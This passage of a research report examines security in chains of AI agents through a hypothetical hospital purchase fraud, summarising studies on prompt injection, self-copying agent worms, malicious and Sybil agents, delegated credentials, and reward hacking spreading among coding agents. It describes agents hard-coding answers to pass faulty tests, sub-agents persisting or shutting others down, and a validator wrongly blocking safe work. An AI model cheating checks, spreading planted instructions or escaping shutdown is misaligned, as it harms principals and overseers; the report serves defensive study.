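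The lost warning may not explain the errors, because warnings also went missing with the false expert note, and their loss made no clear difference to the answer. Another possible cause is that an orchestrator that delegates has no occasion to check for itself. The orchestrator made about half as many tool calls when it delegated, averaging 3.2 instead of 6.3 with the combined forgeries. Wang and Mannby treat this as a hypothesis because they did not test requiring a delegating orchestrator to make one check of its own.

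A further experiment added a third agent, an aggregator, at the end of the chain. An attacker deceived a worker, which then reported to the aggregator, and the aggregator never saw the source. Five different aggregators repeated the error in 751 of the 757 trials in which the worker was deceived. This is not very surprising, since the worker's report was their only information. When the aggregators also received the source, they made no errors in 780 trials, although the workers were still deceived as often as before.

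This suggests some simple defences. In one test with a real product, delegation led to 15 errors in 40 trials. Requiring the sub-agent to quote the original record reduced this to 3, and warning that the files might be unreliable reduced it to 1, a difference too small to show which works better. Telling the orchestrator to read the record itself eliminated the errors, but an orchestrator that rereads everything saves no work by delegating. The orchestrator could instead reread only the records on which a payment depends.

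These defences need an available record and a detectable flaw. Wang and Mannby always left the genuine record in the store, but the hospital's fraudster may have invented a supplier with no genuine record.

### What a new sub-agent inherits

B may hand its searching to a sub-agent, which many agents can create while they work. Cai and colleagues studied what a sub-agent receives from its parent. They mainly tested OpenClaw, a popular open-source personal agent, and found four weaknesses.

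First, a long-lived sub-agent could receive all of its parent's memory. In one demonstration, the main agent had a rule to open a certain file whenever a keyword appeared. It was then told to create a sub-agent to tell jokes about history. When the keyword came up, the sub-agent also opened the file, although nobody had told it about the rule.

Second, sub-agents had access to almost all tools, whatever their job. One ran a program that had nothing to do with its task and set that program to restart at every login. Third, a parent agent and its sub-agent did not share later changes. In one test, the main agent recorded that a file was safe while a sub-agent was changing its contents, and neither learned what the other had done. Fourth, one sub-agent could shut down another with the same parent just because it received a message requesting this.

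These weaknesses are worse in combination. Suppose B reads the fraudster's page and then creates ten sub-agents to search ten directories. If they inherit B's memory, all ten start with the planted instruction. Y might notice the instruction and delete it from B, but the ten sub-agents would keep their copies. One of these sub-agents might also shut down the sub-agent that Y uses to look for fraud.

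Cai and colleagues show that these attacks can happen but do not measure how often. They also switched on command-line access, which made the second weakness more serious than under the default settings. Still, they reproduced the attacks with models from five other vendors, so Y could not fix the problem by switching to a better model. Two other frameworks, Hermes and Agent Zero, gave sub-agents a short description of their role instead of the parent's full memory, and did not offer long-lived sub-agents. This limited the spread of planted text, but Cai and colleagues attribute the limit more to missing features than to deliberate security design. They propose, among other measures, giving each sub-agent only the memory its role needs and fixing its permissions when it is created.

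### One malicious agent in the chain

So far, every agent in the chain was honest, though one was deceived. An agent can also be malicious from the start or come under an attacker's control, and this does more damage where no orchestrator oversees the task. *Attacks and Defenses in Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems* (Laws, Lazou and colleagues, 2026) examines "hop-by-hop" delegation, in which each agent does the part of a task that it can, then chooses another agent for the rest. The hospital's purchase would have worked this way if B had picked C without going back to A.

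Laws and colleagues ran teams of four agents on puzzles whose clues were spread across the team, and made one agent, chosen at random, malicious. With the model gpt-6.1-sol, the team solved 91% of the puzzles when all four agents were honest. The malicious agent took part in about 70% of tasks, and it could spoil every one of those, either by returning a false answer or by rewriting the task so that the others solved the wrong problem. The 100% failure rate they report counts only the tasks it took part in, so it could spoil about 70% of all the tasks the team would otherwise have solved.

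Subtler attacks succeeded less often. A malicious agent that inserted a false intermediate result into the chain spoiled 46% of the tasks it touched, because later agents sometimes corrected the error. With a smaller model, Qwen3.8-27B, they corrected it less often, and the attack spoiled 86% of them.

Other attacks left most of the answers correct. One malicious agent padded the task with useless text, which made the others read 7.7 times as much, but the team still solved 84% of the puzzles. The extra reading costs money, yet a customer who only checks whether the answer is right would not notice the attack. Nor would a hospital that only checks whether the gloves arrived.

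A malicious agent could also ask an honest one about its earlier work. With gpt-6.1-sol, the honest agent revealed about 94% of the text of past tasks relevant to the current one. Qwen revealed 55%, because it refused more often. The stronger model was less secure here, which again makes it hard to say which agent is weakest. If C remembers what it paid for other hospitals, B might learn this by asking.

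The honest agents in these tests had no special defences, and the malicious agent acted alone. Laws and colleagues also built a signed record, described in a later section, that helps an auditor identify the malicious agent afterwards.

### Instructions that copy themselves

Planted text can contain instructions for an agent to pass the text on. In 2024 Cohen, Bitton and Nassi demonstrated this with Morris II, named after a 1988 internet worm. AI applications that processed the planted text repeated it in their output, and other applications picked it up from there. Prompt Infection, another 2024 demonstration, spread instructions directly from one language model to another within a multi-agent system.

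Both relied on an agent repeating the text soon after reading it. By 2026 researchers had made such attacks last longer. In *AgentWorm* (2026), a message leads an agent to add planted text to its own settings file. The software loads this file at the start of every session, so the text survives a restart. The agent then treats the text as part of its standing instructions and adds it to messages that other agents will read. *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* extends the attack across several platforms and concludes that reading can be more dangerous than writing in such systems. Traditional security focuses mostly on who can alter a file, but an agent may change its behaviour just because it has read one.

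If each affected agent sends the text to $k$ others and each of those adopts it with probability $p$, one affected agent leads to $kp$ more on average. The text tends to keep spreading if $kp$ is above 1 and to die out if it is below 1. With ten contacts and a probability of 0.2, the average number of newly affected agents doubles each round and, starting from one agent, passes 1,000 in the tenth. With a probability of 0.05, it halves each round. Small improvements in each agent's resistance, or limits on how many others it may contact, can therefore greatly reduce the spread.

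The probability also changes as the text spreads. In one version of *AgentWorm*, the model rewords the text each time it passes it on. This evades filters that look for exact copies, but the instruction loses some of its meaning with each rewording, which limits how far it can spread. These are all research demonstrations, so they show what is possible but are little evidence of how common such attacks are.

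### How many faulty agents can a group survive?

An obvious defence is to involve several agents in each decision, so that one bad agent cannot settle it. Computer scientists studied this long before language models. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease asked how a group can agree when some members may send anything to anyone, including different messages to different members. They imagined generals around an enemy city who can communicate only by messenger, and some of whom are traitors. Engineers now call this kind of arbitrary failure in a computer a Byzantine fault.

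One general, the commander, sends an order to the others. A good method must meet two conditions:

1. All loyal lieutenants obey the same order.
2. If the commander is loyal, they obey the order that the commander sent.

Three parties cannot meet both conditions if one may be faulty. Suppose A has to tell B and C whether a purchase is going ahead. A tells C to go ahead, but B reports that A told it to cancel. C cannot tell whether B is lying or A told them different things. Since A may be honest, C has to go ahead under the second condition. By the same reasoning, B has to cancel if A tells it to cancel and C reports being told to go ahead. So if A is faulty and tells them different things, B cancels the purchase while C pays for it, which breaks the first condition.

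A fourth party solves the problem. A sends its message to three others, who tell each other what they received, and each follows the majority. If one of the three lies, each of the other two has two true reports and one false one. If A is the liar, all three compare the same three messages and reach the same decision.

Lamport and colleagues extended this to larger groups. If some method let $3f$ generals cope with $f$ traitors, then three generals could each play the part of a third of the group. A single traitor among the three would play at most $f$ parts, so the method would let three generals cope with one traitor, which is impossible. A group of $n$ therefore needs

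$$n \ge 3f+1$$

to survive $f$ arbitrary faults. Coping with two takes seven members, and coping with five takes sixteen.

The bound applies when nobody can prove what someone else said. With unforgeable signatures, the problem is solvable for any number of traitors, because B could show C the cancellation A signed. The next section describes how agents can sign their messages.

But agents can all agree on a record that is false. In the hospital case, B sent A the record it had actually found. If B had signed that record and sent it to a hundred agents, they would all have agreed on the same false supplier. The signature would have helped an investigator trace the record to B, but the money would still be gone. To catch the false record, other agents would have had to look for the supplier themselves and compare what they found.

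### When one party can pose as many

Suppose A asks ten agents from a public directory whether a supplier is genuine. Ten agents can tolerate up to three arbitrary faults, but a fraudster who knows this only has to register four agents to exceed that limit.

Douceur's *The Sybil Attack* (2002) named the trick of one party posing as several and showed how hard it is to stop. Many systems protect themselves by giving the same job to several strangers, which works only if the strangers are different parties. Without a trusted authority to vouch for them, two strangers can directly prove they are distinct only by doing something one party could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles at the same time.

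Douceur proved that such tests have serious limits. An attacker with ten times the computing power of the weakest acceptable participant can pass as ten participants. If the tests do not all happen at once, the attacker can take them one after another and pass as any number of participants. Letting accepted members vouch for new ones doesn't help, because an attacker with enough false identities can use them to vouch for more. If each attacker can present $g$ identities, a system that tolerates a certain share of faulty identities tolerates only $1/g$ of that share in actual attackers.

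Agents make this attack easy because a person can start another copy with a few keystrokes. Researchers found almost 90 agents for each human principal on Moltbook. At that ratio, one person could supply all ten of A's checkers.

Douceur's result applies only where there is no authority to verify identities, so the risk varies with the governance tier. A marketplace that verifies the company behind each agent can count companies instead of agents. In an open environment, A has no reliable count to use in Lamport's formula.

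### When honest agents fail together

Even checking agents with verified identities can fail together. Suppose A consults four of them from four honest companies, enough to survive one fault. If all four run on the same model, the same false records may deceive all of them, as in the earlier example of A and C. The formula is still correct, but it gives A no protection here because it applies only when at most one checker fails at a time, and these four either all fail or all succeed.

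Real copies of a model come fairly close to this. In *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), three copies of one model judged the same teammate in the card game Hanabi. For various Claude models, all three copies were wrong together between 4.7 and 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. For GPT-5.4-mini, it was 3.5 times as often. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) had small models estimate rough quantities. On three of its four data sets, the errors of two copies had a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would mean they always erred alike.

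The same study also shows why adding more copies does so little. Each copy's answer varies by chance around the model's typical answer to a question. This variation was almost unrelated between copies, so averaging removes it, but averaging leaves the error in the typical answer because every copy shares it.

Bara (2026), in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, gives a way to put a number on this. In a simple statistical model where any two of $m$ reports have errors with correlation $\rho$, the reports are worth as much as

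$$\frac{m}{1+\rho(m-1)}$$

independent ones. At a correlation of 0.9, four copies are worth about 1.1 independent agents. Bara measured a correlation of 0.72 between one model's repeated readings of the same document. At that level, even an unlimited number of readings is worth less than 1.4.

Using different models helps, but less than one might hope. On those three data sets, the errors of different small models had a correlation of about 0.6, which makes four models worth about 1.4 independent ones. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) covered more than 350 models, according to Reid and colleagues. When two of them were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) had three models from different developers vote on how to settle bets about real events. Each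 model was right about 82% of the time. If their errors had been independent, voting would have raised this to about 91%, but it added only one percentage point.

It is also unclear how a buyer should choose a diverse set of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* found that errors were more similar among models from the same developer and among more accurate models. The study of small models found no clear difference between models of the same family and others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting providers may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and recommends measuring how the models behave. If accurate models do make similar errors, a company that picks the four most accurate may get less protection than it expects.

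The studies above mostly measured errors on ordinary questions. A fraudster can do more harm by looking for a record that deceives a popular model and then using it against every company that runs that model.

### When many reports have one source

Four different models will also fail together if they all read the same false page. The voting models often got the same questions wrong because the evidence they retrieved was ambiguous or misleading.

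Bara compares this to Douceur's attack, except that here one piece of evidence is counted as many. In more than 20,000 calls to a language model, Bara had agents report on invented documents and combined their reports as if they were independent. With one report on one document, the estimated range contained the true value 94% of the time. With 32 reports on the same document, the range was much narrower and contained the true value only 26% of the time. The problem disappeared when each report came from a different document.

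To know how much the reports are worth, A needs to know where each came from, which it cannot tell just from how similar they are. Two honest investigations may produce identical reports, and two very different reports may retell the same page. Bara tested a filter that groups similar reports to count the sources behind them. Changing the wording shifted its count by 1.4 on average, but a fourfold change in the real number of sources shifted it by only 0.04.

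This affects what counts as due care. After the fraud, X could truthfully tell the hospital that four agents from four companies had approved the supplier. But if all four had relied on the fraudster's page, their approval was hardly better evidence than B's search result. One call to a phone number from the official company register would have been a better check than the four approvals.

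## How can identity and permissions be controlled along a chain of agents?

Checks on a supplier will sometimes fail, so it also matters what a deceived agent can do. A false record can do less damage if A, B and C each have only the permissions they need for their part of the purchase. To enforce these limits, whoever receives a request needs to know which agent sent it, whom that agent acts for and what that principal allowed.

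*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) describes how agents often impersonate their users, for example by operating a web browser as if they were the user. If a hospital's agent ordered supplies this way, the supplier's records would show that the hospital's buyer placed the order, although the buyer never saw it. The paper instead proposes an access token, a kind of digital pass, that identifies both the user who delegated the authority and the agent that may use it.

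### How authenticated delegation works

South, Marro and colleagues (2025), in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, propose a version with three tokens:

1. A user token identifies the principal. An identity provider issues it after the principal logs in.
2. An agent token identifies the particular agent and can list its abilities and limitations.
3. A delegation token connects the other two. It lists what the agent may do, when the permission ends and where to check whether the principal has withdrawn it. The principal signs this token.

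The principal signs the token with a secret key that no one else holds. Anyone can use the matching public key to check that the principal signed the token and that no one has altered it since. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, two standards that already let people give a calendar service access to their airline bookings.

Each agent in a chain should pass on only the rights that the next agent needs. Reid and colleagues recommend this because a sub-agent that inherits all of its supervisor's rights can misuse any of them. Software can enforce this limit by giving a sub-agent only the rights that appear in both its supervisor's credential and its own role description. OAuth does not do this by itself. Muruaga (2026) points out in *Bounded Agents* that OAuth tokens can record a whole chain of agents acting for one another, but the standard provides no way to calculate how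 their rights should shrink at each step.

### The hospital's purchase with credentials

Suppose the hospital signs a credential that lets A, until Friday, spend up to €60,000 on gloves from suppliers on an approved list. A gives B the right to search for suppliers and C the right to pay for one order of up to €50,000. A cannot pass on rights it lacks, so C can pay only suppliers on the list.

B again returns the false record, and A again places the order. This time the payment fails at the last step because the fraudster's account is not on the list. X's software could also refuse the payment earlier, when A places the order. B's narrow rights would stop it from ordering a payment itself, but they make no difference here because the fraudster only needed B to return a record.

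The hospital would still lose the money if it had let A buy from any supplier. Every signature would be genuine, B and C would have fewer rights than A, and the price would be within the limit. The hospital would also lose the money if a clerk had carelessly added the fraudster to the approved list.

The list also removes most of the benefit of using B to find suppliers the hospital does not already know, because A can buy only from familiar ones. The hospital could compromise by letting A spend up to €500 with a new supplier and requiring a buyer's approval for anything larger.

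Such an approval protects the hospital better if it covers one particular payment. According to *Provable Authority* (2026), Google's Agent Payments Protocol turns a user's approval into a signed "mandate" tied to the contents of the transaction. If an agent changes the account number after the buyer approves a payment, the mandate no longer matches and the payment fails. The mandate is still valid, however, if the buyer approves the fraudster's account because B's record looked convincing.

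### Why the check should sit outside the agent

In the original case, C skipped its check of the supplier. If C's language model were also in charge of checking credentials, C could skip that check too. Ordinary software between C and the bank can apply the hospital's rules without reading any text the fraudster wrote.

Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this arrangement on a chain of four agents: a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that reviews requests and an executor that can change a database of emails. They ran 60 tasks, 24 of them unsafe, through the chain three times each. To simulate a serious attack, they replaced the validator with a program that approved every request and held the key for signing approvals.

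Without defences, the executor ran every unsafe task. The researchers then made it check a signed token for the specific task and a separate policy that lists which actions are allowed on which data. After that, it ran none of the unsafe tasks, although the validator still approved all of them.

A smaller experiment tested each check alone. The token check stopped no unsafe tasks, because the attacker could sign valid tokens, while the policy check stopped all of them. Similarly, a fraudster who stole X's key could sign orders in A's name, but Z could still refuse to pay anyone not on the hospital's list. Signatures should help against attackers who don't have the key, but this experiment did not test that.

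The perfect score depends on a perfect policy. Safin and colleagues copied their first policy from the labels they used to grade the tasks. They wrote a second policy by hand without the labels, and it worked equally well, but they had written the tasks themselves, whereas a hospital has to write its policy without knowing what the next fraud will look like.

In a second attack, the researchers planted a false approval in a document. The validator, this time a working language model, never approved an unsafe task. But the planted text made it so strict that it blocked 49% of the safe ones, and no later check could undo this. Adding an agent that removed false approvals before they reached the validator reduced this to 7%. The validator then approved about 4% of the unsafe tasks, but the policy stopped those. The planted approvals were conspicuous, so subtler ones might be harder to remove.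 All of these results come from one model in one small system.

### Harmless permissions that combine into harm

Suppose A is allowed to add suppliers to the hospital's approved list and to order payments to approved suppliers. Each permission is reasonable, but together they let A pay anyone. Muruaga gives the example of an agent that is allowed to read confidential documents and to send email outside the company. It can leak the documents without breaking any single rule.

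*Bounded Agents* therefore puts a gateway between the agents and their tools. The gateway records the types of action agents take during a session and refuses any action that would complete a forbidden combination. Some combinations have more than two parts. For example, a rule that covers only reading a confidential file and sending external email might not stop an agent that reads the file, copies its contents into another file and sends the copy to a colleague.

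Muruaga proves that this works under three conditions: every forbidden outcome requires some pair of actions, the list includes such a pair for each outcome, and the gateway checks one action at a time. The gateway records whichever action of the pair comes first, then blocks the other. The proof is short because the hard part is writing a complete list. When Muruaga removed one pair from the list in a test, the success rate of data theft rose from 0% to 39.9%.

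A second theorem limits the damage an agent can do further down a chain. Each resource $r$, such as a file or a database, gets a damage score $b(r)$ between 0 and 1. Agent $i$ has a set of permitted resources $R_i$, a damage ceiling $\beta_i$ and an amount $c_i$ that the chain has already used up. It can reach only

$$\{r \in R_i : b(r) \le \beta_i - c_i\}$$

From one agent to the next, the permitted set cannot grow, the ceiling cannot rise, and the amount used cannot fall. A sub-agent can therefore never reach a resource that its supervisor could not reach.

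By default, each agent gets 70% of its supervisor's ceiling. Muruaga gives illustrative scores of 0.72 for a customer's personal record and 0.40 for a shared team document. If nothing has been used up, an agent with a ceiling of 1 can reach both, while its sub-agent, with a ceiling of 0.7, can reach only the document. Two levels below the sub-agent, the ceiling is about 0.34, which is too low to reach either.

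But this theorem compares each agent only with the one above it. If A gives ten sub-agents a limit of €50,000 each, they could spend €500,000 between them unless they share one budget. *Provable Authority* proposes reserving the money from a shared budget before issuing a credential that works for a single payment.

### How well the limits worked

Muruaga tested the gateway on three public collections of attacks. InjecAgent consists of prepared cases in which an agent has already read planted instructions. Agent Security Bench has 400 attack tools, some disruptive and some stealthy, across ten scenarios. AgentDojo simulates office work, banking, travel booking and a workplace chat. For AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's action directly after the agent's first legitimate one, so the results do not depend on whether the model would have resisted the attack.

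| Attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---|---|
| InjecAgent, data theft | 100% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, other direct harm | 100% | 60.4% |
| AgentDojo, sending out data or money | 75–100% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, destruction | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| AgentDojo, manipulation | 90.5% | 12.1% |
| Agent Security Bench, disruptive attacks | 100% | 0% |
| Agent Security Bench, stealthy attacks | 100% | 30% |

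The second row matters most for the hospital. The attacks that succeeded in that row needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. C's payment to the fraudster is such an action, since paying suppliers is C's job. Muruaga leaves checking details such as the account number to other software.

The gateway might still have prevented the loss, because it requires a single-use approval for actions with a high score for damage, irreversibility and sensitivity. The approval covers the exact action and its details. A payment of €50,000 to a new supplier would probably have needed this approval, so somebody would have seen the supplier's name before the money left.

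The stealthy attacks that succeeded used tools that send data out, which the test setup had mislabeled as tools that write data. The existing rules would have refused these attacks if the labels had been right, so the gateway also depends on somebody classifying each tool correctly.

These limits also stopped some legitimate work. In 949 trials with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share of tasks the agent completed fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused everything that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person gave the approvals. The gateway's decision took less than a millisecond.

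Progent, an earlier system that applies handwritten rules to each tool, also stopped every attack in a comparison on AgentDojo, and agents using it completed about as many tasks. Careful rules for individual tools may therefore provide much of the benefit on such tests. Muruaga personally designed the tests of more adaptive attackers, and none of the results come from a working business.

An attacker can also spread the steps over two sessions, because the gateway starts a new record for each one. If A adds the fraudster to the list on Monday and orders the payment on Tuesday, the rule against combining these steps won't stop the payment. Similarly, X's gateway would have no record of what C does at Z unless the companies shared their histories.

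### Controlling which agents can make contact

Z could also prevent unknown agents from sending C any requests. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, built a system for this around a central registry, which they call the Provider. If Z and X both used it, A would reach C as follows:

1. Someone at Z registers with the Provider, which verifies that they are a real person. They then register C, with a list of agents that may contact it and a supply of one-time keys.
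2. A asks the Provider for access to C. If A is on the list, the Provider sends it C's address and one of the keys.
3. A and C use the key to set up a shared secret. C then gives A a token that expires after a set time or number of requests.
4. A attaches the token to each request. The two agents communicate directly, and A returns to the Provider only when it needs a new token.

Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight attacks, including expired tokens, tokens stolen from another agent and an agent that tried to register copies of itself. SAGA blocked seven, but in the eighth, an attacker with a valid token could contact its victim until the token ran out. SAGA would also let the fraudster's order through, because it reaches C from A, which is on the list.

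SAGA adds little delay compared with the time language models take. With two agents and the Provider each on a different continent, it added 0.165 seconds to tasks that took the models 27 to 364 seconds.

### Relying on whoever issues identities

SAGA's protection depends on an honest Provider. In *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026) show that an attacker who took over parts of the Provider could register agents without verifying the people behind them, steal users' login details or let forbidden agents make contact. If Z asked to deactivate C, a corrupt Provider could discard the request and reply that it had deactivated C.

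The strongest defence is to run several copies of the Provider that must agree on each operation, using methods that build on work on the Byzantine generals problem. This cut the number of common requests the system could handle to about 1% of the original. Watching the Provider's logs for misconduct kept about 95% of the capacity, and letting agents' owners send test requests kept about 85%. These two methods aim to detect a dishonest Provider, so some harm may happen before it is caught. Laws and colleagues also tested a mixed system that uses the multiple copies only for the most privileged agents. A payment agent like C would be an obvious candidate.

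Even an honest Provider poses a privacy problem, because it can observe which agents contact each other and could learn a good deal about a hospital's business. South and colleagues discuss verifiable credentials, which let the holder reveal only the facts a request requires. A could prove that it may spend €50,000 without revealing which employee authorised it. These credentials need not depend on one central provider, but the established systems have better-tested ways to renew and withdraw permissions.

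### Withdrawing permission in the middle of a task

Suppose the hospital learns of the fraud after A has placed the order but before C has paid. It withdraws A's permission, but C's credential is valid until Friday. Reid and colleagues argue that a change in permissions must interrupt agents that are already working, and that software should check the current permission before every consequential action. In their earlier example, the buyer lowered the spending limit too late because the agent had checked its limit only once.

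Checking permission before each payment requires a connection to the service that confirms it. If that service is down, Z must either pay without confirmation or stop all payments, including those to legitimate suppliers. Muruaga's gateway blocks requests in such cases, which is safer but could leave a hospital without gloves.

Credentials that expire quickly reduce the need for such checks, but agents have to renew them more often. In SAGA, an agent that sends 100 requests has to contact the Provider ten times if each token covers ten requests, but only once if a token covers all 100. However, an attacker who took over the agent just after it received the larger token could send 100 requests before needing another.

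Credentials are hardest to revoke in open environments. Reid and colleagues note that without a central service in contact with everyone who might check a credential, there is no reliable way to announce that it has been revoked. The usual substitute is a short expiry time, which works poorly for long-running agents.

Withdrawing an agent's permissions does not recover money already spent, so Reid and colleagues also suggest a clearance period during which a principal can cancel a deal. A hospital that needs gloves the same day might not accept the delay.

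Sub-agents can also keep running after the agent that started them stops. If B has created ten sub-agents to search ten directories and Y shuts B down, all ten may continue with nobody in charge. Reid and colleagues recommend that a supervisor's shutdown also shut down everything below it, that every agent have a maximum lifespan, and that platforms cap the number of sub-agents and the resources they can use. The lifespan limit and the caps still help if the shutdown signal gets lost.

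Such a signal may also not be binding on other companies. X can stop A, but it can only ask Y and Z to stop B and C. It would help if invalidating A's credentials also invalidated those of B and C. C might keep running, but the software between C and the bank would refuse the payment.

### How far standards have come

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched an AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. National Law Review's *NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) connects it with a request for information about agent security and a concept paper about agent identity.

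Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) mostly pose questions in their concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They ask how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, how to handle delegation, and how to give an agent only the rights it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will do. They propose building on existing standards, including OAuth, OpenID Connect and the Model Context Protocol, which already uses OAuth to authorise agents. Their project would cover agents inside organisations and leave external agents from untrusted sources for later, so it would not help one agent judge another it does not know.

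The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), but the demonstration project was still only planned in November. By then, NIST staff had begun a series of posts on the subject with Fisher's *Back to the Future* (2026) and Booth's *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026).

More general work is further along. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. Jadhav (2026), in *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems*, reports that they cover how to issue, verify and withdraw tokens. But US official Doug Cossa acknowledged in PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) that the government did not yet have a unified way to identify AI agents across its agencies.

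Payment companies have moved faster. Besides Google's protocol, *Provable Authority* lists a protocol from OpenAI and Stripe that standardises how agents check out at online shops, and one from Visa that lets merchants verify an agent's identity. An agent that works with more than one payment company may have to support several of these protocols.

### What works at each governance tier

Most of these controls are already available under singular governance. Reid and colleagues think the technology for linking agents to accountable people is mature, but agents often share an account or use an employee's login. If the hospital ran A, B and C itself, it could give each agent its own identity and send all their actions through one gateway.

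Under federated governance, companies X, Y and Z could agree on a shared identity service and on the meaning of terms such as "authorise payment". They could also require both agents to restate a deal before it becomes binding. Limiting combinations of actions is harder, because the companies would have to tell each other, or a mediator, what their agents had done. Reid and colleagues also warn that vendors may adopt incompatible standards.

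Technical standards for decentralised identities exist, but in open environments no widely trusted body issues these identities to agents. Reid and colleagues compare this with the web, where Let's Encrypt, a free service, helped make encrypted connections nearly universal by issuing certificates automatically. Nobody has built an equivalent for agents, so X has to rely mainly on the limits it sets for A.

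### When permission differs from intention

The hospital's buyer would probably describe the task in ordinary words, such as "buy gloves from a reputable supplier at a fair price". Software cannot reliably enforce "reputable" or "fair", and a language model might interpret them differently from the buyer. South and colleagues suggest having a model translate such instructions into precise rules, which the user approves and ordinary software enforces. Here, the rules might be a list of suppliers and a maximum price.

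Precise rules still allow bad decisions. A could order three times as many gloves as the hospital needs and stay below €60,000. Muruaga says that *Bounded Agents* does not determine whether a permitted action is the right one. Tighter rules would prevent some mistakes but would also block useful purchases more often or send more of them to the buyer for approval. South and colleagues warn that people who receive too many approval requests start granting them without proper review.

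A valid credential may therefore settle only part of a dispute. If the hospital had let A buy from any supplier, X could prove that A had permission to place the order, but the hospital could reply that it had never meant to pay a supplier that did not exist.

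## Do agents in groups behave worse than agents alone?

An agent that stays within its permissions may still behave differently when it works with other agents. Z might test C alone on a thousand payments and find that it checks the supplier every time, but C might skip the check when it works in a group. Vaid (2026) studied this kind of change in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, using 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and six commercial models, and fixed the design and predictions of each experiment in advance.

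### How cheating spreads

The experiments concern reward hacking, in which an agent gets a passing score by exploiting a flaw in how its work is graded. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its program expected a wrong answer, so every correct program failed. The instructions forbade changing the tests or writing code for particular test inputs, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could stop and explain or submit correct code that failed, while a cheating agent might add a line that returned the wrong answer for the faulty test's input.

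When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file that showed the code each teammate had submitted in the previous round, labeled "accepted" or "rejected". An automatic check accepted any code that passed the tests, including cheats. When the file contained an accepted cheat, 94% of agents cheated, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work.

The gap between 7% and 94% overstates the effect of a teammate's example. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members already cheated. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which stated that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents that received this sentence, 30 cheated. Of 68 team members with an empty file and without the sentence, 4 did. Being in a team therefore made little difference by itself. The comparison between 94% and 4% is also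 weak because the teams in which somebody cheated may have had problems that were easier to cheat on.

A later experiment avoided both difficulties by varying only the number of accepted cheats in the file. Adding one raised the cheating rate from 44% to 96% with gpt-5.6-luna, the model used in most of the experiments, from 9% to 86% with gpt-4.1, and from 17% to 58% with gpt-5.6-terra.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 trials where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. But Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found a different order among models. They trained some agents until the agents cheated, then gave the resulting code to other agents as examples. The share that copied the cheat ranged from almost none to about 85%. The earlier Claude Opus 4.7 was among the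 most likely to copy it, and GPT-5.5 was among the least. A company therefore cannot assume that its agents will resist bad examples because an earlier model from the same developer did.

Hu and colleagues also explain why cheating may spread on hard tasks and die out on easy ones. Suppose each agent looks at $k$ earlier programs that passed the tests, and a small share $x$ of them are cheats. The chance of seeing one cheat is about $kx$. If the agent then copies it with probability $\theta$, it produces a new cheat with probability $k\theta x$. If honest attempts pass with probability $u$, the share of cheats among passing programs changes in each round by a factor of about

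$$R=\frac{k\theta}{u}$$

With five examples and a 10% chance of copying, $R$ is about 0.6 if agents solve 80% of the problems honestly, so cheating dies out. If they solve only 25% honestly, $R$ is 2, and the share of cheats doubles each round at first. The agents are equally willing to cheat in both cases, but when the problems are hard, there are fewer honest solutions to copy.

### Does rejecting a cheat stop it?

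Rejecting a cheat helped, but many agents still cheated. In one of Vaid's experiments, 96% of agents copied a cheat labelled "accepted". When the file also stated that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, 68% still copied it. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw these cheats cheated anyway.

Vaid considers two explanations. An "accepted" label may act as permission, which would explain why agents copied accepted cheats more often. But agents can also see from a cheat how to pass the faulty test, which no honest program can pass. Rejecting the cheat removes the permission but leaves the method visible. Removing rejected cheats from the file might therefore work better, but Vaid did not test this.

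Honest agents could slow the spread of cheating by speaking up early. When the cheat had no label, a message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule cut the number of agents that cheated from 54 to 18 of 84. In another experiment, 61 of 80 agents cheated when there was no warning, 12 after one warning, and 2 after two. But once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% cheated despite a warning.

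Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the work of six neighbours without any labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three more rounds, but reached only 12% when 64 planted honest agents posted warnings. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Some of this difference may not be due to the neighbours, because a few agents cheated before any neighbour had.

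### Does cheating carry over to other work?

Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty file. When they continued in the same conversation, 70% cheated, compared with 32% of agents whose first file had also been empty. When fresh agents took over with only the first agents' notes, 39% cheated. In the large networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on their second problem. Starting a new agent for each job may therefore prevent much of the carry-over, provided the new agent does not read the old cheats in a shared file.

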